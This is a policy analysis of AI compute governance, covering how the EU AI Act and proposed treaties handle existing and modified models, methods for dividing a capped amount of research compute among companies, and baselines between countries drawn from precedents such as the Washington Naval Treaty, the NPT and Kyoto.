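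Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every modification of an older model should get the same extra time to comply as the model itself. The law firm thought it would be "farcical" for a minor change to trigger duties that did not yet apply to the original model. It also pointed out that a small firm can't properly document its changes to a model whose maker hasn't yet had to document the original. The compute test addresses most of this concern, because a company that makes a minor change has no duties as a provider. If a change is large enough to meet the test, the modifier usually has to document only that change. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must assess the risks of the modified model, possibly without the original developer's documents.

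If every modification had been exempt, as the firm wanted, anyone could have given an old model more training than its maker did and released the result under the old deadline.

### One model from release to replacement

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases it in the EU in March 2025. The model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, but the developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply because the model was on the market before August 2025.

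In February 2026 the developer uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the model to reason. This is half the original amount, but the deadline stays the same because the developer is modifying its own model.

In June a retailer uses 10²¹ FLOP to adapt the model for customer service. This is far below a third of the original compute, so the retailer has no duties as a provider of the model.

In September a software company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to make the model better at programming. If the company knows that the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or 10²⁵, and the company is well below it. If the developer has kept the figure secret and the company can't estimate it, the limit is only 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the company becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the other duties, apparently without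 any extra time.

In January 2027 the developer releases a successor, based on a new pre-training run, and must comply for that model immediately. In June, two months before the deadline, it withdraws the old model. By then the old model has been on the market for 27 months, and the developer has never had to meet the Act's duties for it.

### Old models under a treaty

The drafters of a cap have to decide whether people may still run, change or distribute existing models that exceed it. This question is harder because the drafters consider such models too dangerous to train.

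*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the strictest rule. Its summary describes a ban on developing systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, but Article II of the draft treaty also bans deploying, transferring, possessing and using them, with no exception for systems that predate the treaty. All of the roughly thirty public models that exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP as of April 2025 would have been illegal to keep. Governments would have had to get people to delete copies of open-weight models from their own computers, and could hardly have verified that people had done so.

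The draft also provides for a review of the threshold at least once a year, with the expectation that it will be lowered as algorithms improve. If governments cut it by a factor of three after one year, the limit would fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a model of 5 × 10²³ FLOP that was legal when they signed would become illegal to own. Companies would have little reason to invest in models just below the limit. That may be the intent, but it would also make support for the treaty harder to win.

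*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, sets its limit at the same 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it to training. Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using existing models safely, but their draft would restrict further training of a finished model to 10²³ FLOP. That is a hundredth of the amount an outsider could add to the model in the example above before the European Commission treated the result as a new model.

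Scher and colleagues accept that this exemption depends on timing. They argue that if a developer has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or one that could automate a large part of AI research, governments would need to control its use as well. The second kind of model could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for the limits on hardware. Their plan is to stop before such models exist, because they expect controls on use to be more invasive. AI companies now use their latest models to develop the next ones, so governments would have to check whether such models already existed on the day they signed.

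The proposal treats existing hardware similarly. Governments would let existing chips keep running but would have to find them, since monitoring only new chips would leave a large unmonitored stock. The proposal acknowledges that letting existing chips run makes the agreement more fragile. A country that already has the chips could break out of the agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if everyone had dismantled their chips and chip factories.

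*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on running AI as well as on training it. An existing model could then be legal to own but illegal to run above a certain speed, regardless of when it was trained. Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through security features in AI chips. This could work well for new chips, but an old model on old chips would be harder to control.

How the treaty counts compute also affects what owners may do with old models. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that people disagree about whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also later training and use. If only pre-training counts, the owner of a model just below the cap can keep improving it without limit. If use counts towards the same total, a permitted model could become illegal because many people use it. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10²³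 FLOP under a cap of 10²⁴ would reach the cap in 20 days if its owner spent 10²² FLOP a day on answering customers, which takes about 300 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. A separate limit on speed, like Aguirre's, avoids this problem.

A cap on training does not by itself stop the owner of a permitted model from running copies of it on ten times as many chips. If the danger comes from the amount of work a model does, exempting one existing model may allow much more of that work than was being done when the treaty took effect.

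### Sunk costs and expectations

The argument for exempting existing products is that companies relied on the old rules when they spent money, and their customers built other things on top of those products. The European Union says it exempts older high-risk systems to provide legal certainty, allow time to adapt and avoid disrupting their use. Adding a safeguard later also often costs more than including it from the start.

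Suppose a safeguard costs €1 million to include in a new product and €10 million to add to a finished one, and it prevents €2 million of harm a year. In a finished product with three years of use left, it would prevent €6 million of harm, which is less than it costs. In a new product that will last five years, it would prevent €10 million of harm, ten times its cost. On these figures, lawmakers should require the safeguard only in new products.

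Before the law exists, however, the developer can include the safeguard for €1 million or leave it out and risk having to add it later for €10 million. If it expects the law to apply to existing products, it should include the safeguard as soon as it thinks the chance of such a law is above 10 per cent. If it expects an exemption, it has no financial reason to include the safeguard. The prospect of an exemption therefore helps to increase the number of unsafe products that would otherwise need refitting. It may also lead developers to rush products out in time to qualify.

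Companies may doubt an advance announcement that nobody will be exempt, because they know lawmakers will find the original case for exemptions persuasive again once the products are on the market. A cutoff date in the past, such as the day the government first proposed the rule, is more credible because nobody can change what they did before it.

The reliance argument is stronger for customers than for frontier developers. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system in 2024 may have had little idea what the law would require in 2028. Large AI developers have followed these debates for years, and some have publicly asked for binding limits, so they can hardly claim that a limit surprised them. This supports the EU's decision to give general-purpose models only a delay. It also suggests that lawmakers could protect customers' existing use without letting the manufacturer sell more copies.

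A moratorium on new data centres would raise the same issue about buildings. The owner of a half-finished site has spent a great deal in reliance on its permit, much more than the owner of a site with only a permit. But neither site contains any working chips, so an exemption for sites under construction would mostly exempt computing capacity that doesn't exist yet, and could allow several years of growth during the moratorium.

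### Power stations and AI models

Under New Source Review, a programme in the US Clean Air Act, a company that builds a large new power station must install modern pollution controls. The owner of an older one does not have to until they make a major modification, and routine repairs don't count. This exemption gives the owner a reason to keep repairing the old plant instead of replacing it, and to avoid improvements that might count as major, even if they would make the plant more efficient.

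The EU's rule for high-risk systems creates a similar incentive. A seller keeps its exemption by leaving the design unchanged, so it may delay an improvement that would make the product safer. Under the rule for general-purpose models, a developer may change its own model as much as it likes, and only a new pre-training run makes the new duties apply before August 2027. Until then, the developer has an incentive to keep building on an old run.

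Developers of frontier models probably have little incentive to keep an old model just to stay exempt. A power station can run for decades and still sell the same electricity as a new one, but a two-year-old chatbot competes with much better ones, and few developers would give up a new model to avoid some documentation and testing. Systems inside hospitals, factories and public offices are more like power stations. Buyers have to train staff and connect other equipment when they install a new system, so they may prefer to keep one that works. The 2030 deadline for public authorities limits this for some of the longest-lived systems, but private buyers have no such deadline.

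A cap on new models would also change frontier developers' incentives. Models are short-lived because developers keep replacing them with better ones. If a treaty stopped this for twenty years, the best existing models would remain the best available, and exempt models could stay in service for as long as old power stations have. The owners of the best models would have a lasting advantage over anyone who had stopped development earlier.

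## Dividing a capped amount of compute among companies

If a government caps the total compute an industry may use for research, it also has to decide how much each company gets. Different methods can give very different results. In an invented example, three companies, A, B and C, use compute to train models and test new ideas. In year 1 they use 100, 100 and 20 units. In year 2, A chooses to use only 60, while B grows to 140 and C to 40, bringing the total to 240. From year 3, the law caps the total at 180 units.

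### Five ways to divide 180 units

The formula for historical allocation is:

allowance = cap × company's past use ÷ total past use

If the reference period is year 2, A gets 180 × 60 ÷ 240 = 45 units, B gets 105 and C gets 30. If it is year 1, A and B get 81.8 each and C gets 16.4. A gets 36.8 fewer units under the later year because it held back, while using the earlier year nearly halves C's allowance because C was still small then.

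For these three companies, an equal percentage cut from year 2 levels gives the same result as historical allocation based on that year, though legislators may think of them as different policies. Reducing the total from 240 units to 180 is a 25 per cent cut, which takes the companies from 60, 140 and 40 units to 45, 105 and 30 under either rule. The results differ only if a fourth company arrives, because a cap still limits the total and a list of percentage cuts does not.

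Equal shares are simpler:

allowance = cap ÷ number of companies

Each company gets 60 units. B has to give up more than half of its research, while C can expand by half. The law also has to define "company" carefully. If B registered two subsidiaries as separate developers, the cap would be split into four shares of 45 units and B would hold two of them.

Under a benchmark allocation, the regulator sets a standard amount of research compute per unit of service delivered to customers:

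allowance = service delivered × benchmark

Suppose A, B and C deliver 50, 40 and 10 units of service. A benchmark of 1.8 gives them 90, 72 and 18 units, which uses up the whole cap. The regulator could also choose a stricter benchmark, such as the lowest ratio of the three companies, which was A's 1.2 units of research compute per unit of service in year 2. The companies would then get 60, 48 and 12 units, and the regulator could auction the remaining 60 or keep them for newcomers.

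This kind of benchmark makes less sense for AI research than for cement. A cement plant that burns less fuel per tonne is more efficient, but research compute is used to develop next year's model, so a low ratio of research compute to compute for serving customers may only mean that a company has many customers. Company A does well under this benchmark because it sells the most, and a reckless company with the same sales would get the same allowance.

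In an auction, the government raises the price until the companies want exactly 180 units between them. Suppose each €1 million in the price of a unit lowers A's demand by 3 units from its year 2 use, B's by 5 and C's by 2. At €6 million, total demand has fallen by 60 units to 180. A buys 42 units, B buys 110 and C buys 28, and the government collects €1.08 billion.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
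| Use in year 2, before the cap | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| Historical allocation on year 2, or an equal percentage cut | 45 | 105 | 30 |
| Historical allocation on year 1 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 16.4 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Benchmark allocation by service | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Auction | 42 | 110 | 28 |

### What trading changes

If companies can trade their allowances and their demand is the same as in the auction, they should end up with 42, 110 and 28 units whichever method the government chose. A company with more units than it wants at €6 million each sells the rest, and a company with too few buys more, so the method determines who pays whom.

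| Method | A (€ million) | B (€ million) | C (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical allocation on year 2 | +18 | −30 | +12 |
| Historical allocation on year 1 | +239 | −169 | −70 |
| Equal shares | +108 | −300 | +192 |
| Benchmark allocation by service | +288 | −228 | −60 |
| Auction | −252 | −660 | −168 |

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, derive the same result for a company that runs AI models. In their model, *x* is the number of FLOP the company uses. More FLOP improve its models, but by less and less, so the remaining error is 1/*x*ᵏ. Each FLOP costs *a* to run, and an allowance for one FLOP costs *b*. Without a cap, the company does best by using

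*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

and with tradable allowances it does best by using

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)).

If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The number of allowances the company received does not appear in the second formula and only determines how many it sells or has to buy.

This depends on a market in which no company is large enough to move the price and every company is willing to sell. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and they are rivals. B might buy more allowances than it needs to keep C small. If A held back in year 2 because it thought the research was dangerous, it might refuse to sell to B. With an allowance of 81.8 units, A could stay at 60 and leave 21.8 unused, which would bring the industry's total down to about 158. So the choice of method can affect the total amount of research as well as the companies'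 finances, and giving a cautious company more allowances may reduce that total.

Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, notes that tradable permits are common in environmental and natural-resource law but rare elsewhere, with a few exceptions such as taxi licences, liquor licences and airport landing slots. The best evidence on how to hand out allowances therefore comes from pollution permits.

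### How the EU carbon market changed its method

The EU launched its carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, in 2005. It caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry, and the owner of each plant must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide the plant emits. Until 2012, national governments gave away nearly all the allowances, mostly in proportion to past emissions. This spared companies a sudden new cost and made the system easier for them to accept.

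When the EU's carbon market began, governments had poor emissions data and good reasons to be generous to their own industries, so they gave out too many allowances. In 2006 the first verified figures showed that plants had emitted less than their allowances permitted, and the price collapsed. By the end of 2007 an allowance was worth almost nothing, partly because owners could not carry it over into the next period.

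Electricity companies also made large profits from allowances they had received free. A generator that burns coal uses up allowances it could have sold, so it treats their market price as a cost and tries to recover it from customers. Household bills rose even though the companies had paid nothing for most of their allowances.

Historical allocation also put cleaner plants at a disadvantage. Suppose two steelworks each make a million tonnes of steel, but one emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other 1.5 million. If each gets free allowances for three quarters of its past emissions, the dirtier plant gets 1.5 million tonnes' worth and the cleaner one about 1.1 million. The cleaner plant then has to buy allowances to keep emitting 1.5 million tonnes, an amount the dirtier plant can emit for free.

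In 2013 the EU made auctions the normal method, and most power stations had to start buying their allowances. They could pass the cost on and faced little competition from abroad. Manufacturers still got free allowances, because the EU feared that they would otherwise move production to countries without a carbon price, a problem known as carbon leakage. But the number each plant got now depended on a benchmark for its product, set at the average emissions of the most efficient tenth of plants. With a benchmark of 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, each steelworks in the example would get 1.5 million allowances. The cleaner one would need no more, and the dirtier one would have to buy half a million or cut its emissions.

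The EU still used past figures, multiplying the benchmark by each plant's past output. The later rules, which Bornstein and Bedi cite, use a rolling two-year average and adjust the allocation when output changes by more than 15 per cent. A 2023 reform scheduled free allowances for steel, cement and several other products to end by 2034, with a charge on the carbon content of imports replacing them as the means of preventing leakage.

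AI regulators could learn from this that free allowances are a poor way to compensate companies that can pass the cost on to their customers. The EU took eight years to move away from historical allocation. AI regulators would have less time to correct a bad start, because companies' shares of AI compute can change much faster.

### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi propose a market for AI, modeled on carbon markets, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Each year, companies above a certain size would receive free allowances for the power they use to run models for customers. Companies could sell their allowances or save them for later, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding them. The plan leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI development would be harsh and would damage research.

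The plan uses a benchmark formula:

allowance = FLOP used × benchmark power per FLOP × assistance factor

Suppose two companies each run 100 blocks of computing, the benchmark is 10 units of power per block, and the assistance factor is 1. Each company gets 1,000 units. If the first needs 8 units per block and the second needs 12, the first has 200 units left to sell and the second is 200 short.

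Bornstein and Bedi rejected equal shares as unfair. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and if it got the same allowance as a much smaller company such as Harvey AI, it would probably have to turn some of them away. This is a good argument against equal shares when the cap covers running models, but a much weaker one when it covers research, because a company can lose half its research compute and still serve all its customers.

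A more serious problem is that the formula limits power per FLOP but not the total, because a company that runs twice as many FLOP gets twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies become more efficient, and they offer the model above as proof that companies would use fewer FLOP. But the model assumes each company's allowance is fixed. Under the proposed formula, a company at the benchmark that runs an extra block this year would get power for an extra block once the figures are updated, which cancels much of the cost. To limit total compute, a government would have to scale everyone's allowances down to fit a fixed amount, as in the three-company example.

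The assistance factor gives the regulator a lot of discretion. The regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it for one that broke the rules last year or behaved like a monopolist. A factor of 0.5 would halve a company's allowance. Companies would therefore have a strong incentive to lobby over the factor, and a government could use it against a company it disliked.

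### Auctioned permits in AI 2040

The main proposal for auctions comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes its permit proposal. Countries would cap their total production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and let companies trade the permits freely. The state would pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), countries would use the scheme to hold growth to one doubling a year.

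These permits cover building chips, whereas the allowances in the three-company example cover using them for research. A company that already owned many chips would therefore start with an advantage, but that advantage would shrink quickly. If the permits let the total stock double every year, chips from before the scheme would make up an eighth of it after three years.

Growiec and colleagues compare the plan to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax on capital, because companies have to buy the permits before they build anything. But the chips and robots would still belong to a small group of owners, and only the income from them would be spread more widely.

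Séb Krier, who used to work for the UK government, objects that Plan A "creates state-administered scarcity rents". A scarcity rent is the extra money people will pay for something because there is not enough of it. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group denies that it wants a central planner and argues that its plan would bring more companies to the frontier and let the public see what they were doing.

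Krier's complaint applies to any cap tight enough to constrain companies. In the three-company example, 180 units are worth €1.08 billion at the auction price. Auctioning the units instead of giving them away would move that value from the companies to the public, which seems a point in favour of the auction. But Krier has reason to worry about what a government does once it depends on the money. With the demand assumed above, cutting the cap from 180 units to 120 would double the price to €12 million per unit and raise revenue to €1.44 billion. A government that had promised everyone a dividend might be tempted to set the cap for revenue instead of safety.

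### Required shares of each company's compute

AI Futures Project also has a domestic proposal that does not divide up a total. Each frontier company would have to use at least a set share of its own compute to serve outside customers, for example 70 per cent, and another share, for example 25 per cent, for safety research whose results it publishes. These figures would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. Rodriguez and Cox report that in the interview, Daniel Kokotajlo of the same group suggested a looser split of 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research and development.

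Auditors inside the companies would check what the chips were doing. A company could try to evade the rule by having an outside customer generate training data and then buying the data, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their own customers.

The safety share has a different weakness, which is that much research makes models both safer and more capable. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, so that a company using this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. In modelling the policy, the group still assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. It suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raising it once the publication rules work.

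Under a share rule, a company's allowance does not depend on how much research it did before. Suppose A and B each have 300 units of compute in total and C has 100. Under the 5 per cent limit, A and B may each use 15 units for capabilities research and C may use 5. B gets no more than A, even though it did more than twice as much research in year 2. A's allowance is also no smaller for having moved its chips from research to customers. If A had held back by buying fewer chips, its total compute and therefore its allowance would be smaller.

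The rule also lets a company do more research by buying more chips. If B doubles its compute to 600 units, its research allowance doubles to 30. It has to use 420 of the 600 units to serve customers and 150 for open safety work, so it needs enough demand to make the purchase worthwhile, which slows B down but doesn't stop it. If all three companies increased their compute fourfold a year, their combined research allowance would grow from 35 units to 140 after one year and 560 after two. It would pass the 180-unit cap in the earlier example after about fourteen months.

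AI Futures Project lists absolute limits and control of the chip supply as other ways to slow AI down, and either could close this gap. But a government that limited the supply of chips would again have to decide which companies could buy them. The group would also adjust the shares as auditors measured how fast capabilities were improving, which could close the gap too if the government acted quickly enough. If compute grew fourfold in a year, the government would have to cut the 5 per cent share to 1.25 per cent just to keep the amount of research constant.

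A share rule has the advantage of applying the same percentages to every frontier company. The group argues that a government could not easily use such a rule to punish a particular company, whereas Bornstein and Bedi's assistance factor would make this fairly easy. The same percentages can still be harder on some companies than others. A research company with few customers could not use 70 per cent of its chips to serve them, and might have to leave many idle.

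### Incumbents and newcomers

Dividing allowances according to past use in year 2 gives B 58 per cent of the permitted research compute. Newcomers would have to buy allowances from competitors that may not want to sell. If the shares never change, B keeps its lead whether or not its research is good. Bornstein and Bedi already regard frontier AI as an oligopoly and worry about the power it gives to a few companies. Free allowances based on past use would give that oligopoly legal protection.

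Two philosophers writing about countries' carbon emissions have nevertheless defended giving weight to past use. Carl Knight argues in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014) that people in high-emitting countries usually have to give up more to reach a given lower level, and that on several common views of fairness this strengthens their claim to allowances. Among AI companies, equal shares would require B to cut its use from 140 units to 60, while C could grow. B may have hired researchers and signed long leases expecting to continue at its earlier level.

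This argument is weaker for compute than for carbon. A coal-fired power station without allowances may be worth very little, but B can use the chips it takes away from research to serve customers, or rent them out. Its losses would mostly be abandoned training runs and staff with too little to do. These losses are temporary, so they justify a larger allowance only for a year or two. A government could average the historical and equal shares at first, which would give A, B and C 52.5, 82.5 and 45 units, and then move to equal shares or an auction. It could also compensate B with money instead of extra allowances.

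Luc Bovens's *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011) bases a case for grandfathering on prior use itself. John Locke argued that people can acquire a right to unowned land by working it, as long as they leave enough and as good for others. Countries that built their economies around emissions when the atmosphere seemed to have plenty of room might have a similar but limited claim to keep using it.

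A cap on research doesn't take away the chips that AI companies bought and lawfully used. If the cap's purpose is safety, it rations permission to do something that may endanger other people, and having done a lot of it before seems a poor reason to be allowed more. The argument also favours use from before anyone expected a limit. In the three-company example, that might support using year 1 as the baseline, when A and B were equal, but would hardly support counting B's extra 40 units in year 2 if a cap was already under discussion. Companies also have an incentive to raise their figures before a cap, which is a further reason to choose the earlier year.

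A year 1 baseline disadvantages C, which was then a young company still catching up, but the regulator could reserve part of the cap for small and new companies. Reserving a tenth would set aside 18 units and reduce the shares of A and B under that baseline only from 81.8 to 73.6 units each.

An auction is open to newcomers from the start, but it favours companies with plenty of cash. The government could limit any one company to half the allowances. In the example, B would then get 90 units instead of 110, the price would fall to €2 million, and A and C would buy 54 and 36. The limit would have to cover resale too, or B could buy the other 20 units from A and C. The limit would also reduce the government's revenue from €1.08 billion to €360 million, which might be hard to accept for a government that had promised a dividend.

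## Baselines between countries

A freeze on AI compute stops the leading country from pulling further ahead and the country behind it from catching up. Which of them gives up more depends on how fast each was adding compute and on what negotiators decide to count.

### American and Chinese shares

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, using the same research, puts China's share at 18 per cent by number of chips, but China's chips are weaker on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent by the chips' electrical power.

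Counting by owner gives a lower figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, includes both and estimates the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. That would be about 16 per cent of the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), if the two estimates cover the same date. ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within a factor of ten.

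China's baseline could more than triple depending on the definition, and smuggled chips would be especially awkward to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China would get a larger allowance under a freeze if it declared them, but the United States is unlikely to want to reward breaches of its own export law. If the limit were a low ceiling, China would do better to hide them. If the baseline went by territory, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would be credited to the host country. For example, the Chinese company ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI policy.

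### Four limits for two countries

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China. The ceiling of 30 units in the table is an arbitrary example.

| Limit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 72 | 10 |
| Equal cut of 50 per cent | 36 | 5 |
| Equal ceiling of 30 units per country | 30 | Up to 30 |
| Ban on training runs above a common threshold | 72 now, free to grow | 10 now, free to grow |

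The freeze and the equal cut both preserve a ratio of about seven to one. Whether that is bad for China depends on what would have happened otherwise. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, and rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. If those trends continue, a freeze would keep China from falling further behind. But Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will grow to about 15 per cent by 2031, and a freeze would prevent that growth. A Chinese government that believed this second forecast, or expected more from Huawei than Epoch AI does, would regard a freeze as a bad offer.

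An equal ceiling shifts the burden to the United States, which would have to switch off more than half its chips while China could triple its stock. It's hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this unless the ceiling was very high, and then it would restrict nobody for years.

A ban on large training runs is easier to present as equal treatment. Ten thousand H100s can finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and the United States and China both have far more chips than that. With the limit set at 10²⁵ FLOP, neither could lawfully train a larger model, but the United States could still do seven times as many runs at the limit as China and serve seven times as many users. If the threshold were instead the size of the largest run so far, American companies would have to stop there while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. Negotiators could choose the threshold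 without knowing how many chips each country has, but inspectors would need that information to enforce the ban because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they have to monitor every combination of chips large enough to break it.

### Battleships in 1922

The closest precedent for a freeze is the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, in which five powers limited their battleships and battlecruisers. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing that the powers stop building immediately, scrap many ships, and base the size of their remaining fleets on existing strength. The treaty eventually allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

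The powers disagreed about how to measure existing strength. The United States had fifteen large warships under construction, and its experts counted each in proportion to how complete it was. On that basis, Japan had about 60 per cent of American strength. Japan wanted 70 per cent, and its experts argued that a ship unable to fight shouldn't count, which would have helped Japan because the Americans had more unfinished tonnage.

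Hughes had put the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* on his list of unfinished vessels to scrap, but Japan insisted that it was already in service. Japan kept it and scrapped an older ship. In exchange, the Americans finished two more battleships, and Britain, which had completed only one large warship since the war, could build two new ones. Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio and an American and British promise not to further fortify most of their Pacific bases.

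Of the countries that had built few new battleships, France fared worst at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. It had put its steel and labour into the land war after 1914 and let its battleship programme lapse. Its delegates asked for 350,000 tons of battleships and got half of that, the same as Italy. Because the baseline was drawn from existing fleets, France's limit would have been just as low if it had stopped building for the sake of peace. Britain did better because it had the bargaining power to demand new ships when others kept theirs.

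A compute freeze would raise the same argument about half-built data centres as there was about unfinished ships. Counting them in proportion to how complete they are would probably favour the United States, given its share of new chips. It would also reward any country for building during the negotiations.

### The nuclear cut-off

Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no country could qualify by rushing to test a bomb once the text was final. Five countries met the condition, including China, which held its first test in October 1964, little more than two years before the cutoff.

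All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons, including countries that could have built them and chose not to. Sweden had run a weapons research programme for years but signed on the same terms as countries with no reactors. India, which could already separate plutonium, refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974. After the test, it could still have joined only as a non-nuclear state. An amendment to change the date would need the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states that are now members.

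In return, the treaty gives the other countries a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to pursue negotiations on disarmament. But that promise has no deadline, whereas the cut-off date took effect as written.

An AI treaty could similarly let countries keep models above a certain size if they had trained them before a given date, while forbidding new ones of that size. Setting the date in the past would prevent a rush to train models before the cutoff, but it would still leave a country that could have trained such a model and held off permanently without one.

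### Kyoto's old base year

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most rich countries' emission limits for 2008–2012 as a percentage of their 1990 emissions. The European Union had to cut by 8 per cent and Japan by 6, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at the 1990 level. Several former communist countries could choose an earlier base year, from before their economies shrank.

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, measured cuts from 1990, so countries could count reductions they had already made since then. Britain had replaced much of its coal with gas in those years and had already made a good part of its required cut. Countries got no such credit for reductions made before 1990. Japan had greatly reduced the energy it used per unit of output after the oil crises of the 1970s, but its 6 per cent cut was measured from 1990, after those savings.

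The same base year gave Russia and Ukraine a large surplus of allowances. Russian emissions had fallen by more than a third during the 1990s, mainly because factories closed. A country that emitted 100 units in 1990, had a limit of 100 and now emitted 65 could sell allowances for 35 units without taking any action to cut emissions. Critics called these allowances "hot air" because a buyer could use them to emit more at home without a matching cut elsewhere.

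Negotiators tried to fix this in the Doha Amendment of 2012, which covered 2013–2020. It cancelled any part of a country's eight-year allowance that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010. This removed the hot air, but it also removed the room to grow for any country that had deliberately cut its emissions by more than Kyoto required. Ukraine and Belarus objected strongly.

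An older base year for AI would protect both a country that had slowed down by choice and one whose chip imports had collapsed under sanctions. Both would have allowances to sell if the treaty permitted trade.

### Kigali's future base years

The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Rich countries' baselines come mainly from their HFC use in 2011–2013. Most developing countries, including China, use 2020–2022 for their baselines, and a smaller group, including India and several Gulf states, uses 2024–2026. Developing countries had only begun to adopt HFCs by 2016, so baselines from earlier years would have limited them to very low use.

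For the larger group the formula is:

baseline = average HFC use in 2020–2022 + 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline

Governments could no longer change the HCFC part of the baseline, because it is based on 2009–2010 figures for HCFCs, the older gases that HFCs replaced. They could still change the first part, since a country that used one extra tonne of HFCs in each of the three years raised its baseline by a tonne. A country may use its full baseline from 2024 to 2028, 90 per cent from 2029, 70 per cent from 2035 and 50 per cent from 2040. The three extra tonnes therefore let it use another 16.4 tonnes by the end of 2044, and a fifth of a tonne each year after that. A country that had switched to cleaner gases by 2020 lost this extra allowance, though the fixed HCFC part made the loss smaller.

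Countries that are behind in AI could ask for future base years on the same grounds, but this would loosen the limits much more. According to Stanford HAI, world AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a baseline set four years after signature would be more than a hundred times the level at signature.

### The American chip caps of 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration set compute limits for most of the world without negotiating them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) did this by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Close allies such as Britain and Japan faced few limits, and China and Russia remained barred. Every other country got a default cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). TPP multiplies a chip's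 speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s.

The US cap on chip exports was the same for each country it covered, regardless of the country's size or earlier purchases, so India and Singapore got the same amount. Only exports from 1 January 2025 counted towards the cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so countries that had stocked up earlier apparently kept their old chips and still got a full allowance. A government could up to double its cap by making security commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. Companies with secure, approved data centres had separate allocations that didn't count against the country's cap.

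Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) reported that a leaked draft from December 2024 set a cap of 507 million TPP for 2025, rising to 1,020 million by 2027. The draft limited approved data centres to a size about twelve months behind the largest training clusters that officials expected companies to build. That limit would have risen from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 two years later. The reference point was therefore the American frontier, so countries in the middle group could grow quickly but not catch up with it.

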